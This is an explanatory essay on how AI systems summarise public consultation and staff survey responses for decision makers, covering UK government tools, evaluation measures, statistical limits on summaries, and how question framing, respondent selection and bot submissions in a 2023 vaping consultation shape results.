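# What is lost, and who gains, when AI summarises a group's opinions for a decision maker

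## How AI summaries of group opinion are made and who uses them

An AI summary of group opinion is a short account of what many people wrote in answer to an open question. A language model does some or all of the sorting and writing. Governments order such summaries after public consultations, and employers order them after staff surveys. The input can run to thousands of free-text answers, far more than a minister or chief executive will read. The output is a table, a few quotations or a page of prose. The decision maker is the person or body that reads the summary and acts on it. The commissioner is whoever orders the summary and sets its questions, instructions and length. A department that consults the public on its own policy is usually both.

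In a hypothetical example, a hospital group asks its staff what would most improve their work and receives 1,000 comments. About 300 concern rotas, and 30 report a faulty infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. The personnel department commissioned the survey, and the group's board will get a one-page summary. The pump comments may be the most urgent, but they are a minority position, meaning a view held by a small share of respondents, whether or not those respondents belong to a demographic minority.

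### The manual practice

Before language models, analysts read and sorted the responses themselves. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), a technical report on the British ministry's own system, describes the usual method. Researchers read a sample of responses, attach descriptive labels to passages and group the labels into a list of themes. A theme is a short label for a point that several responses make, and survey researchers call the agreed list a codebook. The ministry's guidance recommends a sample of 100 to 200 responses, though some teams keep reading until they find no new themes. Analysts then go through the remaining responses and tick the themes that each one mentions. Finally, someone counts the ticks and writes a report.

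This method could also miss rare points. In a random sample of 100 of the hospital's 1,000 comments, an average of three will mention the pump, and about one such sample in 25 will contain no pump comments. An analyst who finds three still has to decide whether they make a theme. In the largest consultations, analysts sometimes sorted only a sample of the responses.

The Incubator for AI, a team in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), builds software for the civil service, including a consultation tool called Consult. According to DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's public transparency record, there was no standard process before it, and teams often spent many months on the free-text answers. Many departments hired outside consultants. DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* puts the cost at up to £100,000 per consultation.

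### Five steps from question to reader

The AI process follows the same general steps as the manual one. Someone asks respondents a question, a model drafts a list of themes, a model matches the themes to the responses, a person or a model writes the summary, and a reader acts on it.

The commissioner chooses the wording of the question and the channel for answering it, and respondents then decide whether to answer. If the hospital had asked only about working hours, it would have received fewer comments about pumps, and no software used later could have recovered the missing ones.

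The next step is to draw up a list of themes. As DSIT described Consult in May 2025, the software first adds background to the question, typically from a summary of the consultation's aims. The model then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, lists the topics batch by batch, merges duplicates and rewords the topics in neutral language. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". The policy team running the consultation then adds, edits or removes themes, a stage that the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) calls theme sign-off.

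The Department for Transport's tool, CAT, makes several separate passes over the responses in shuffled order and merges the results into a list of themes. It also lists what the department calls golden insights, which are points that only a few respondents raise but that could matter a great deal for policy. Staff read a random sample of responses, which takes one to five hours per hundred, and correct both lists. They can remove themes they consider unimportant for policy.

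The number of themes in the list, and the boundaries between them, depend a good deal on the model. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models matched human labels of whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 93% to 96% of the time, but the average number of distinct themes ranged from 137 to 237 depending on the model. Some of that gap is probably a difference in wording, since each model made up its own one- or two-word labels. Still, an official who checked only the support-or-oppose figures would not have known that the lists differed so much.

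In theme mapping, the model marks which themes on the list, if any, each response mentions. CAT has several models do this and keeps a theme only if a majority of them assign it. The result is a table with a row for every response, a column for every theme and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. If a nurse writes that shifts change at a day's notice and that the pump on her ward keeps stopping, her response gets a 1 under "rotas". If the list contains "infusion pump", it gets a 1 there too. If the list contains only "equipment", her warning is counted with complaints about printers, and if it contains neither, the table doesn't record the pump problem.

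Who writes the summary varies by system. With Consult and CAT, civil servants look at the theme counts, go back to the responses and write the report themselves. Other systems also draft the text. Lambeth, a London council, has a pilot tool that fills a spreadsheet with topics, subtopics, sentiment and a written summary of each topic, according to *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI). In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used AI on public comments about Head Start, a federal programme for young children from poor families. This produced a spreadsheet of tagged comment segments and Word files of draft summaries by topic, according to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*.

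The reader may have an afternoon to explore a dashboard, or ten minutes to read one page. In the second case, everything the reader knows about the responses comes from that page.

An organisation can skip the middle of this process by pasting the responses into a chatbot and asking for a summary. Lambeth tried this first. According to LOTI, a large consultation did not fit into one query, the themes changed from query to query, and some responses were missing from the analysis. Asking only for a summary also leaves no theme list or table of mappings to inspect afterwards.

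### Counts, quotations and prose

What reaches the decision maker takes one of three forms, often in combination, and the losses differ.

Counts of themes leave out people's reasons and what is at stake. The hospital's board would see 300 comments on rotas and 30 on a pump. If parking also had 30 comments, the board could not tell from the counts whether the pump or parking was the more serious problem.

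Selected quotations keep the reasons in the respondents' own words, but they don't show how common each view is. One vivid sentence may express the view of 300 people or only of its author. The most thorough example is probably the system described in *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026), built for responses to the European Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer-protection law. It turned 4,322 submissions into 20,951 verbatim quotations, each linked to its source paragraph. The system's instructions forbade paraphrase, and 99.1% of the quotations matched their source paragraphs when the researchers checked, which is strong protection against invented opinions. But the instructions also asked for the smallest exact quotation that supports a topic, so a respondent's "unless" or "but only if" could easily be left out. Hardly any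 decision maker will read 20,951 quotations, so somebody has to select from them again or rely on the one sample quotation that the dashboard displays for each topic.

Newly written prose is the easiest form of summary to read but the hardest to check, because it tends to lose both the numbers and the link from each sentence to the people behind it. "Some staff raised concerns about equipment" could be based on five comments or fifty. English planning authorities had this problem with PlanAI, a tool that summarises responses to local development plans. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), notes that some of the thematic reports did not at first distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few, and that the teams had to adjust the model's settings.

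### Prevalence, recall, precision and embeddings

Prevalence is the share of responses that mention a theme. In the hospital, it is 30% for rotas and 3% for the pump. The share of all staff who would mention each theme may be different, because people choose whether to respond. The Department for Transport advises its analysts to write "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt".

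Prevalence is also an estimate. CAT shows a 95% confidence interval around each figure, which the software calculates by redrawing the set of responses at random 1,000 times and recounting. For the pump, the interval would run from about 2% to 4%. It accounts for chance in who responded, but not for mistakes in the mapping. If the model missed ten of the thirty pump comments, the board would see a prevalence of 2% and an interval from about 1% to just under 3%, which would exclude the true figure of 3%.

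Recall and precision are the measures for mistakes of that sort. Recall is the share of true items that a system finds, and precision is the share of the items it reports that are true. Say the model marks 25 comments as being about the pump, and 20 of them really are. Its recall is 20 out of 30, or 67%, and its precision is 20 out of 25, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

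F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that comes to 0.73. Evaluators use the same measures on theme lists, where recall is the share of the human analysts' themes that the model also found. In the Department for Transport's blind tests, the model found 124 of the 165 themes that human analysts had identified without seeing its answer.

To test theme mapping, both British teams calculate an F1 score for each response and average the scores. In the Incubator for AI's worked example, the tool assigns themes A and B, a reviewer assigns A, B and C, and the response scores 0.8. This averaging sensibly stops long responses with many themes from dominating the result, but it also gives rare themes very little weight. A tool that mapped 970 of the hospital's comments perfectly and found no theme in the 30 about the pump would have an average F1 score of 0.97.

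Counts and F1 scores need a theme list, so researchers often use embeddings to compare two pieces of free text directly, such as a comment and a summary. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "the pump alarm failed" is (0.9, 0.1), "the infusion device gave no warning" is (0.8, 0.2) and "my shifts change too late" is (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they point at right angles. The two pump comments score 0.99, although the only word they share is "the". The first pump comment and the shift comment score 0.22.

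Researchers use such scores to measure coverage, which is how closely a summary reflects what one respondent said. A summary can score high even when it contradicts the respondent. Many embedding models would place "the pump is safe" and "the pump is not safe" close together, because they concern the same subject in nearly the same words.

### Who uses these systems

The British government is the best-documented user. The Incubator for AI counts around 600 government consultations a year, while DSIT puts the number at about 500. Some receive more than 100,000 responses. The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year. By December 2025, when it published its evaluation of CAT, it had used the tool on 200,000 responses, totalling more than eight million words. It estimated that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. *DfT turns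 to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reported in April that the department had since rolled out the tool. Consult is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, demand exceeded capacity and departments were joining a waiting list, with full rollout across government due in 2027, according to the official sign-up page, *Consult* (2026).

Local authorities are also trying AI summaries. In PlanAI's first trial, the time needed to analyse a set of planning responses fell from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, and five more authorities have since tested it. One of them, Greenwich, had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and three months to process them and revise its plan. MHCLG points out that the first trial's figures cover only part of the job, and that some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool. Greater Cambridge,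 where the tool began, let respondents opt out of AI summarising in its latest local plan consultation. About 5% did, and officers analysed those responses by hand.

In the United States, federal agencies must invite public comments on most new rules and respond to the significant ones, and several agencies now use or are testing AI on the comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is one of them, and that former federal officials warn courts could overturn rules made with AI's help. The National Law Review reports that one regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency is piloting a model that summarises the comments and drafts the replies. Canada's government used language models to process the responses to its consultation about a national AI strategy.

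Governments already collect more input than they can process, which makes AI summaries appealing. Beth Simone Noveck, a scholar of digital government, describes this overload in her essay *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026). She argues that cheap AI analysis shifts the constraint from whether governments can afford to listen to whether they know how to listen well.

It is harder to tell how widely employers use AI summaries, because most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the software. *How Generative AI Is Transforming Engagement Surveys*, an article from SHRM, the American association of personnel managers, describes comment summaries from two survey vendors, Quantum Workplace and Qualtrics, but gives no figures for how many employers use them. Quantum Workplace's director of product marketing suggests that a personnel manager could select a group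 of employees, generate a summary of their comments on returning to the office, and take it to the top executives.

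## Why every summary serves some decisions better than others

A summary can be completely accurate and still suit one decision much better than another. For example, a page about staff views on returning to the office may contain everything executives need to decide how many desks to keep, but be no help in deciding which building to close. A theorem from the 1950s explains why this happens.

### Blackwell's result

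The American statistician David Blackwell studied how to compare two sources of evidence without first settling what the evidence is for. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he called one source more informative than another if a reader of the first can do at least as well as a reader of the second in every possible decision. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, because each is better for some decisions. But a set of responses is always at least as informative as a summary computed from it, because someone who has the responses could write the same summary and act on that alone.

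A better model does not solve this problem. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to groups of language models that vote or debate, and shows that the group's answer is never more informative than the models' combined knowledge.

The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the reader is ideal, meaning they read everything without effort and draw the right conclusions. The second is that the summary is based only on the responses. The second assumption would fail if a language model identified the hospital's infusion pump as a type the manufacturer had recalled and added a sentence about the recall, because the board would then learn something no respondent wrote.

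Statisticians call a degraded copy of a signal a garbling. *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture from QuantEcon, gives an example that can be pictured as a warning light on a machine that is equally likely to be faulty or sound. A faulty machine shows red 60% of the time, amber 30% and green 10%, while a sound machine shows red 10% of the time, amber 30% and green 60%. Someone who sees red can be 86% sure of a fault. Suppose a clerk may report only red or green, and tosses a coin whenever the light is amber. A reported red then means a 75% chance of a fault, and no later processing can restore the 86%, because nobody can tell which of the reported reds were amber. A summary that groups comments about pumps and printers under the theme "equipment" has a similar effect, because its reader can't tell which comments were about pumps.

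A summary loses nothing relevant to the reader's question if it is a sufficient statistic for that question, meaning that the rest of the data adds no further information about the answer. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times to find out whether it is biased. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because the order of the heads and tails adds nothing. But if the question is whether somebody swapped the coin halfway through, the number of heads is not sufficient, because the order also matters.

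Blackwell proved in 1951 that a sufficient summary is as good as the full data for every decision that depends on the question concerned. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) contains his general proof of the converse, which implies that if a summary is not sufficient, an ideal reader would do better with the full data on at least one decision. But a summary can leave out relevant information without harming a particular decision, as long as that information would not have changed what the reader did.

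### The pump and the rotas

To calculate how much a particular reader loses by relying on a summary, we find the best action given each page the reader might see, then average the resulting losses, weighted by how likely each page is.

Suppose the hospital's equipment manager has to decide whether to inspect the pump. Before reading anything, the manager puts the probability of a fault at 0.1. An inspection costs 1 unit (say, a thousand pounds) and catches any fault, while a faulty pump that nobody inspects costs 8. Assume also that staff write about the pump if and only if it is faulty.

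The summary covers the five most common themes. The pump, with 30 comments out of 1,000, is not among them, so the summary is the same whether or not the pump works. The manager therefore still puts the probability of a fault at 0.1. Inspecting would mean a certain loss of 1, while leaving the pump alone means an average loss of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the manager does not inspect. A manager with the full record would inspect only when there was a fault, for an average loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Relying on the summary instead of the full record adds 0.7 to the average loss, even though the summary is accurate and the manager made the best choice available.

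A vague line such as "some staff raised concerns about equipment" can help the manager or make no difference. Suppose it always appears when the pump is faulty, and also appears half the time when the pump works, because staff complain about the printers. The line then raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 to 0.18. Inspecting is worthwhile above 0.125, so the manager inspects whenever the line appears, and the average loss falls to 0.55. But if staff complain about printers so often that the line appears 90% of the time when the pump works, it raises the probability only to 0.11. The manager then does not inspect, so the line does not reduce the loss.

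The same page may leave out nothing the board needs for a decision about rotas. If the board has agreed to review the rotas when more than a fifth of comments complain about them, the figure of 300 is enough to decide, and reading the comments would not change the outcome. But if the board has to choose between longer notice of shift changes and fewer night shifts, the figure does not help, because the 300 complaints could support either option.

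### Common points and decisive points

How much a point matters to a decision depends on whether it would change what the reader does and what is at stake if it does, not on how many people raise it. One reliable report of a faulty pump is enough to justify an inspection, and the other 29 add little. American agencies must answer a significant comment on a proposed rule even if only one person makes it. But a point isn't important just because few people raise it. The hospital's 30 comments about parking, for example, may be harmless.

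Sometimes the rare responses are the best ones to read. Blackwell ended his 1951 paper with a problem that also applies to the hospital. Suppose 3% of staff have reported the pump, 30% of staff work nights, and the manager suspects that the fault shows up mainly at night. The manager has time to check 20 people, and could either look up the shifts of 20 staff who reported the pump or ask 20 night workers whether they reported it. If there is no connection, 30% of the pump reporters will be night workers. If the manager is right, the share might be 67%. Among night workers, the share who reported the pump would be 3% in the first case and 7% in the second, which are much harder to tell apart in a sample of 20. Blackwell proved that sampling from the rarest group is better for every decision that depends on the answer.

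Language models favour some types of information over others when they summarise, and their order of priority doesn't follow the reader's decision. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, asked models for summaries of different lengths and checked which questions each summary could answer. For medical studies, even ten-word summaries included the topic and the condition under treatment, but the study's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often a type of information occurred did not by itself predict whether the models kept it. Putting the topic first suits someone who wants to know what a study is about, but a doctor deciding whether to trust the study needs the design and the significance most.

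*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on decisions directly. The researchers took 300 extracts from the quarterly reports of large American companies and 297 transcripts of calls with investors, and had a language model cut each to 4% or 5% of its length. Two other AI models judged whether the outlook for the company's shares was good, neutral or bad. Their verdicts on a simple summary and on the full text differed for 31.5% of the reports and 24.9% of the calls. AI judges are not perfectly consistent, but rereading the full text changed only 7.0% of the verdicts on reports and 5.7% of those on calls.

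Many of the changed verdicts came from missing qualifications. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. Restoring the missing qualifications brought back the original verdict in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16% to 19% when the researchers restored the same number of other omitted facts. Asking the summariser to keep whatever a reader needs to interpret each point reduced the share of changed verdicts on reports from 31.5% to 21.2%. The study used AI judges and financial texts, so these rates may not carry over to a minister reading about a consultation. But the results do show that a summary can keep the headline facts and still lead to a different decision, which is a separate problem from the loss of minority positions.

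### Readers with little time

But no decision maker is Blackwell's ideal reader. As the economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon*, 2015). At the pace of the Department for Transport's staff, reading the hospital's 1,000 comments would take between 10 and 50 hours. Without a summary, comments usually end up in an archive that hardly anyone opens.

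The pump example partly supports the objection. Suppose the manager has time to read 20 comments chosen at random. If the pump is faulty, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them mentions it, and the manager's average loss is 0.48, compared with 0.8 for the page of five common themes. But a one-page summary that listed every reported equipment fault would reduce the loss to 0.1, and the manager could read it in a minute.

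Economists have also shown that leaving things out can help even a reader who is free to skip them. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning sender who cares only about the quality of the reader's decision, and a reader who also cares about the effort of reading. When there is one issue, the sender should always provide everything. With several, the reader may spend effort on the wrong issue, and the sender can sometimes improve the decision by leaving that issue out. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same economists, gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which each answer is true, false or uncertain. When attention takes moderate effort, the teacher gets the best results by withholding some information. Depending on how much effort it takes, that may mean presenting some clear answers as uncertain or leaning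 to one side on some uncertain ones.

A related model in UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* suggests that a sender who shares the reader's aims should give a firm recommendation when the right action is clear-cut, and full information on the cases in between. For the hospital, that might mean one line telling the manager to inspect the pump and using the rest of the page for the arguments about rotas.

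There is some evidence that summaries can be more useful than full documents in practice, though again with AI as the reader. Lee and colleagues tested this in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. They had several models summarise each document, checked the differences against the original and used the summary that the original best supported. Forecasts made from these summaries had an 8.3% higher correlation with actual returns than forecasts made from the full documents. Forecasts made from simple summaries did worse than both.

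A good summary can beat an unread archive, as the objection says, but in each of these cases somebody knew in advance what the summary was for. The teacher knew the exam, the forecasting product was meant to predict share returns, and a list of equipment faults helps the manager only because someone expected equipment to matter. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, made the same point about compression in general: extracting a relevant summary is "not well posed without a suitable definition of relevance." In their example, a transcript of speech is far smaller than the recording and keeps all the words, but it is little use for identifying the speaker.

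Their method turns the choice into a formula. Let X be the responses, T the summary and Y whatever the reader needs to know. The best summary is the one that minimises

I(T; X) − β × I(T; Y)

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The first term is how much of the responses the summary retains, and so roughly how long it has to be. The second is how much it reveals about Y, and the number β sets how much extra length is acceptable for a given gain in relevance. Given Y, β and the statistical relationship between X and Y, the method can find the best T. It cannot choose Y. If Y is the state of the pump, one sentence will do, and if Y is the best rota, that sentence is a waste of space.

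Even a general-purpose summary serves some decisions better than others. *SelfReflect* (2025) presents a score for summaries of the many different answers that a language model might give to one question. An ideal summary would be as informative about a further answer as the original answers are, which is a version of sufficiency. In the hospital survey, though, a score averaged over further comments would favour common themes. Only about 3 in 100 of those comments would mention the pump, so omitting it from the summary would lower the score very little.

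Readers may not know what they need when they request a summary. ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an essay in a Singapore civil service journal, imagines an official who asks for common patterns in traffic incidents and then wants to know whether rush-hour incidents differ from late-night ones. If the summary has dropped the times of day, the official has to go back to the records. In another example, a case worker reads a summary of a client's history that omits a chronically ill relative in the client's care, and so misjudges how much time and money the client has. A different official might not need that detail. If nobody thinks about the likely decisions beforehand, the prompt and the model's tendencies will determine which ones the summary serves best.

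### When the majority contradicts itself

A summary may not give a coherent account of what a group thinks, even when its purpose is known and it has plenty of space. Suppose three nurses answer a question about staffing, and all agree that the hospital should hire if and only if the workload is too high and hiring would fix it.

| | Workload is too high | Hiring would fix it | We should hire |
|---|---|---|---|
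| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three nurses think the workload is too high, two think hiring would fix it, and two oppose hiring, so the majority's views are inconsistent even though each nurse's are consistent. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already found it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid, most that the defendant's conduct breached it, and most that the defendant is not liable.

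A summary of a group's reasons can even suggest support for a plan that every member rejects. In List and Pettit's workplace example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think they could bear the loss of pay. But none of them accepts all three claims, so they all vote against the plan.

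Counting how many people raise each theme doesn't show which opinions go together. If 600 of 1,000 staff think the workload is too high and 600 think hiring would fix it, the number who think both could be anything from 200 to 600. A full table of the themes each person raised would show the overlap.

List and Pettit prove that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. They consider any rule that turns individual judgments into a group judgment, works for every consistent combination of opinions, and treats all respondents and all claims alike. No such rule can always accept or reject every claim, avoid contradiction and accept what follows from the claims it has accepted. In the example of the three nurses, "the workload is too high", "hiring would fix it" and "we should not hire" each have two supporters, so an even-handed rule has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting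 them is contradictory. Rejecting them means accepting "we should hire", which implies that the workload is too high, a claim the rule has rejected.

A logically consistent summary of what "the staff" think must therefore depart from the majority somewhere. It can follow the majority on the reasons and conclude that staff want to hire, or follow the majority against hiring and reject one of the reasons. List and Pettit describe the first approach as giving some claims priority, and note that people often disagree about which ones. When a language model writes a smooth paragraph about staffing, the reader may not notice that it has put some claims ahead of others.

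The majority's views will be consistent if respondents can line up from left to right so that, on every claim, those who accept it stand to one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of respondents, the majority's views will match those of the person in the middle. A summary can also avoid contradiction by reporting only claims with very broad support. With three claims, each must have the support of more than two thirds of respondents, and with ten claims, more than 90%. But none of the nurses' majorities exceeds two thirds, so the summary would have nothing to report about staffing. List and Pettit warn that a group which acted only on such broad agreement would usually get nothing done.

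A summary can also report that one nurse wants to hire, one thinks the workload is too high but that hiring wouldn't help, and one thinks the workload is acceptable. This avoids the contradiction because it attributes no single opinion to the group, but it takes more space. Two independent claims allow four combinations of opinion and ten allow 1,024, so a summary of a large consultation would have to merge or omit most of them. Reporting the disagreement also doesn't tell the board what the staff want, and the board has to decide for itself whether Ben is right that hiring wouldn't help.

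## Choices made before the AI reads: questions, respondents and themes

Whoever commissions a summary chooses what to ask, whose answers to count, and which themes to sort the answers into. These choices can determine much of the result, whatever software is used later, but readers of the summary rarely see them. If the hospital asks its staff only about working hours, the board may read that "staff concerns centre on rotas" and mistake this for a discovery about the staff. This is laundering of a framing choice, in which a choice the commissioner made reappears in the summary as if respondents had said it. It can happen unintentionally, even when the summary reports every answer correctly.

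A 2023 British consultation involved choices about questions, respondents and themes. The Department of Health and Social Care asked the public about ending tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, and about measures to stop children vaping. Officials analysed the answers with older software, not a language model, so AI can't have caused any problems with the framing.

### What the question lets people say

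Survey researchers test wording with split-ballot experiments, in which they give two versions of a question to comparable samples and compare the answers. In one that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of Americans said the United States should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but 46% of a similar sample said it should "forbid" them. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found a gap in the same direction.

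Schuman and Presser also compared closed questions, which offer a list of answers, with open ones. They asked what matters most in preparing children for life. When the list included "to think for themselves", 61.5% of people chose it, according to the textbook page *Other problems with polls*. Among people who answered in their own words, 4.6% mentioned it. Similarly, few people name the invention of the computer when asked for important events of the 20th century, but many pick it from a list.

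Free-text answers in a consultation respond to open questions, so the prevalence of a theme is the share of respondents who thought of the point and bothered to write it down. That may be far below the share who would agree with it. In the hospital, 30 comments about the pump don't mean that only 3% of staff have had trouble with it. The hospital would have to ask everyone to find out how many have.

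Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that open answers do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. Schuman and Presser, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, were more cautious. They warned that the phrasing of an open question can itself constrain the answers, and they saw no way to discover subtle constraints without comparing open and closed versions. They also found no strong evidence that open questions are better overall.

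Smaller changes can matter too. In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, added a "don't know" option to a question about how courts treat criminals. It also turned an agree-or-disagree statement about women in politics into a choice between two positions. Both changes shifted the answers, and *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports broadly the same effects in 1982. But when Schuman and Presser added a sentence for each side to a question about legalising marijuana, the answers did not change significantly. It is hard to predict which changes will matter, and although a split ballot can show that answers depend on the wording, it can't show which wording is right.

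The vaping consultation document, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023), asked whether people agreed or disagreed that the sale and supply of disposable vapes should be restricted. Respondents could tick "agree", "disagree" or "don't know" and explain their answer in up to 300 words. Just before the question, the document stated that people litter or bin almost five million disposable vapes a week, that the batteries can cause fires, and that 69% of vapers aged 11 to 17 mainly use disposables. An earlier passage described vapes as an effective way for adults to give up smoking, but the passage on disposables did not repeat this.

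79.6% of the respondents whom officials accepted as genuine agreed with restrictions and 18% disagreed. A wording effect as large as the 16 points in Rugg's experiment would not have overturned that majority. The written comments are harder to interpret. Officials reported that environmental harm was a common theme among both supporters and opponents, but the department had just told all of them about it. Many probably cared about it already, and the department could have found out how many by showing some respondents a version without that passage.

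### Who answers

Anyone could respond to the vaping consultation, so the respondents selected themselves. Officials cannot calculate a response rate for such a consultation, because there is no list of people invited. The best they can do is compare the respondents with the population, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) does in its account of the results.

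Children were underrepresented in the consultation, although it was about them. Of the 27,025 individuals in the analysis, 248 (0.9%) were aged 13 to 17, an age group that makes up 5.8% of the population. People aged 45 to 54 made up 24.3% of respondents and 13.2% of the population. The lifetime ban on buying tobacco would apply to people turning 14 or younger that year, and at most 45 of the respondents who gave their age could have belonged to that group.

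Analysts can weight answers so that members of an underrepresented group count for more. Here each of the 45 would have had to count for well over ten people. Weighting also can't correct for whatever led those particular teenagers to hear about a government consultation and respond to it.

Staff surveys have a related problem called non-response, which occurs when the organisation invites everyone but some people don't answer. Suppose the hospital has 2,500 staff, of whom 750 work nights, and the pump fails only at night. Half of the 1,750 day staff write a comment, but only 125 of the night staff do, so there are again 1,000 comments. If 30 of those 125 mention the pump, its prevalence among all the comments is 3%. But if the night staff who didn't answer had trouble with the pump at the same rate, it has affected 180 people, or 7% of all staff.

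No model can infer this from the comments alone. The personnel department could at least compare response rates by shift, where the groups are large enough to report without identifying anyone, and tell the board that five in six night workers did not answer.

### Which answers count

The health department received 118,756 responses to its consultation and excluded 90,835, or 76%, as the work of bots (automated programs). A paper in *Tobacco Control* by Nason Maani (University of Edinburgh) and Anna Gilmore (University of Bath) brought this to wide attention in October 2026. The University of Bath announced the paper in *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

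Excluding the flagged replies reversed the apparent result. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a detailed account of the paper, reports that all but two of the flagged replies answered just three questions, and that over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If every reply had been counted, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to disagree with restrictions, but almost 80% agreed once the flagged replies were removed.

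The Department of Health and Social Care explained its reasoning only in general terms. It said the flagged data did not follow the path of someone filling in the form by hand, and many of the replies were duplicates that arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The update log on its consultation page shows that on 16 October, four days after the consultation opened, officials added IP addresses to the list of data they collected.

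Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification. The department refused their first request for the responses because of the cost, and a narrower request under legal exemptions. It then released a summary table and a data file without the technical details. Still, the result would hold even if the filter made some mistakes. If nearly all of the 27,921 accepted respondents answered the question, about 22,200 supported restrictions and 5,000 opposed them. For opponents to equal supporters in number, about 17,000 of the flagged replies, almost one in five, would have to be genuine.

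Nobody has established who sent the replies. According to the researchers, the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign, but the information they received doesn't reveal its source or any commercial sponsor. The Guardian called the senders AI bots, but the researchers don't say what technology the senders used. None of the flagged replies contained free text, so a simple script could have produced them, and they would not have affected a list of themes.

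A sender with a language model could do more damage, because the model can write thousands of distinct comments. In this consultation, 3,000 invented comments making the same point would have put that point in almost 10% of the accepted responses. The researchers expect screening to become harder as bots improve. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes their warning that bodies with fewer resources may be at greater risk.

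Ireland's health department did not screen responses to its consultation on vaping. It collected no identifying information with the 15,821 responses, so it could not single out any as fraudulent, and it took respondents at their word when they said they lived in Ireland. The government later heard that a vaping firm had offered financial incentives for submissions, according to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, Government told* (2024). However, Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told The Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

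Campaign responses need separate treatment because real people often send them. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 26% of individual responses to an Australian consultation on vaping contained template text from an industry-led campaign. In an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, all but 2,444 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. An analyst who counts each campaign response separately will report little besides the campaign's view, while counting each template once keeps its argument but hides how many people supported it. It is better to report campaign responses and other responses separately, because readers looking for new arguments need different figures from those gauging the strength of feeling.

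Officials can also exclude the views of real people on principle. The health department asked every respondent about links to the tobacco industry, and 307 disclosed some. Citing a World Health Organization treaty, it summarised their views but did not consider them when deciding its policy. It did not ask directly about links to the vaping industry, so it counted responses from vape retailers like any others. Some readers will disagree with the department's choice of whom to exclude, but the report at least states the rule, the reason and the number of people affected.

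### How the theme list takes shape

The third choice is easier to miss because it looks like a technical step. Each stage of Consult affects which points can appear in the final counts.

Consult starts by adding background to the question. This is useful because consultations are full of acronyms and legal terms, which a model may misread without context. But it also means that the model reads the public's answers alongside the department's account of the issue. If the hospital described its survey as part of a drive to improve work-life balance, the model could treat a comment about a pump as a stray remark.

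DSIT's tests are somewhat reassuring, since the model counted answers as relevant more readily than human labellers did. However, the labellers were policy advisers who had worked on the original consultation analysis, and a senior policy adviser decided which labels were correct. A test like this can show whether the model applies the department's idea of relevance, but not whether that idea is too narrow.

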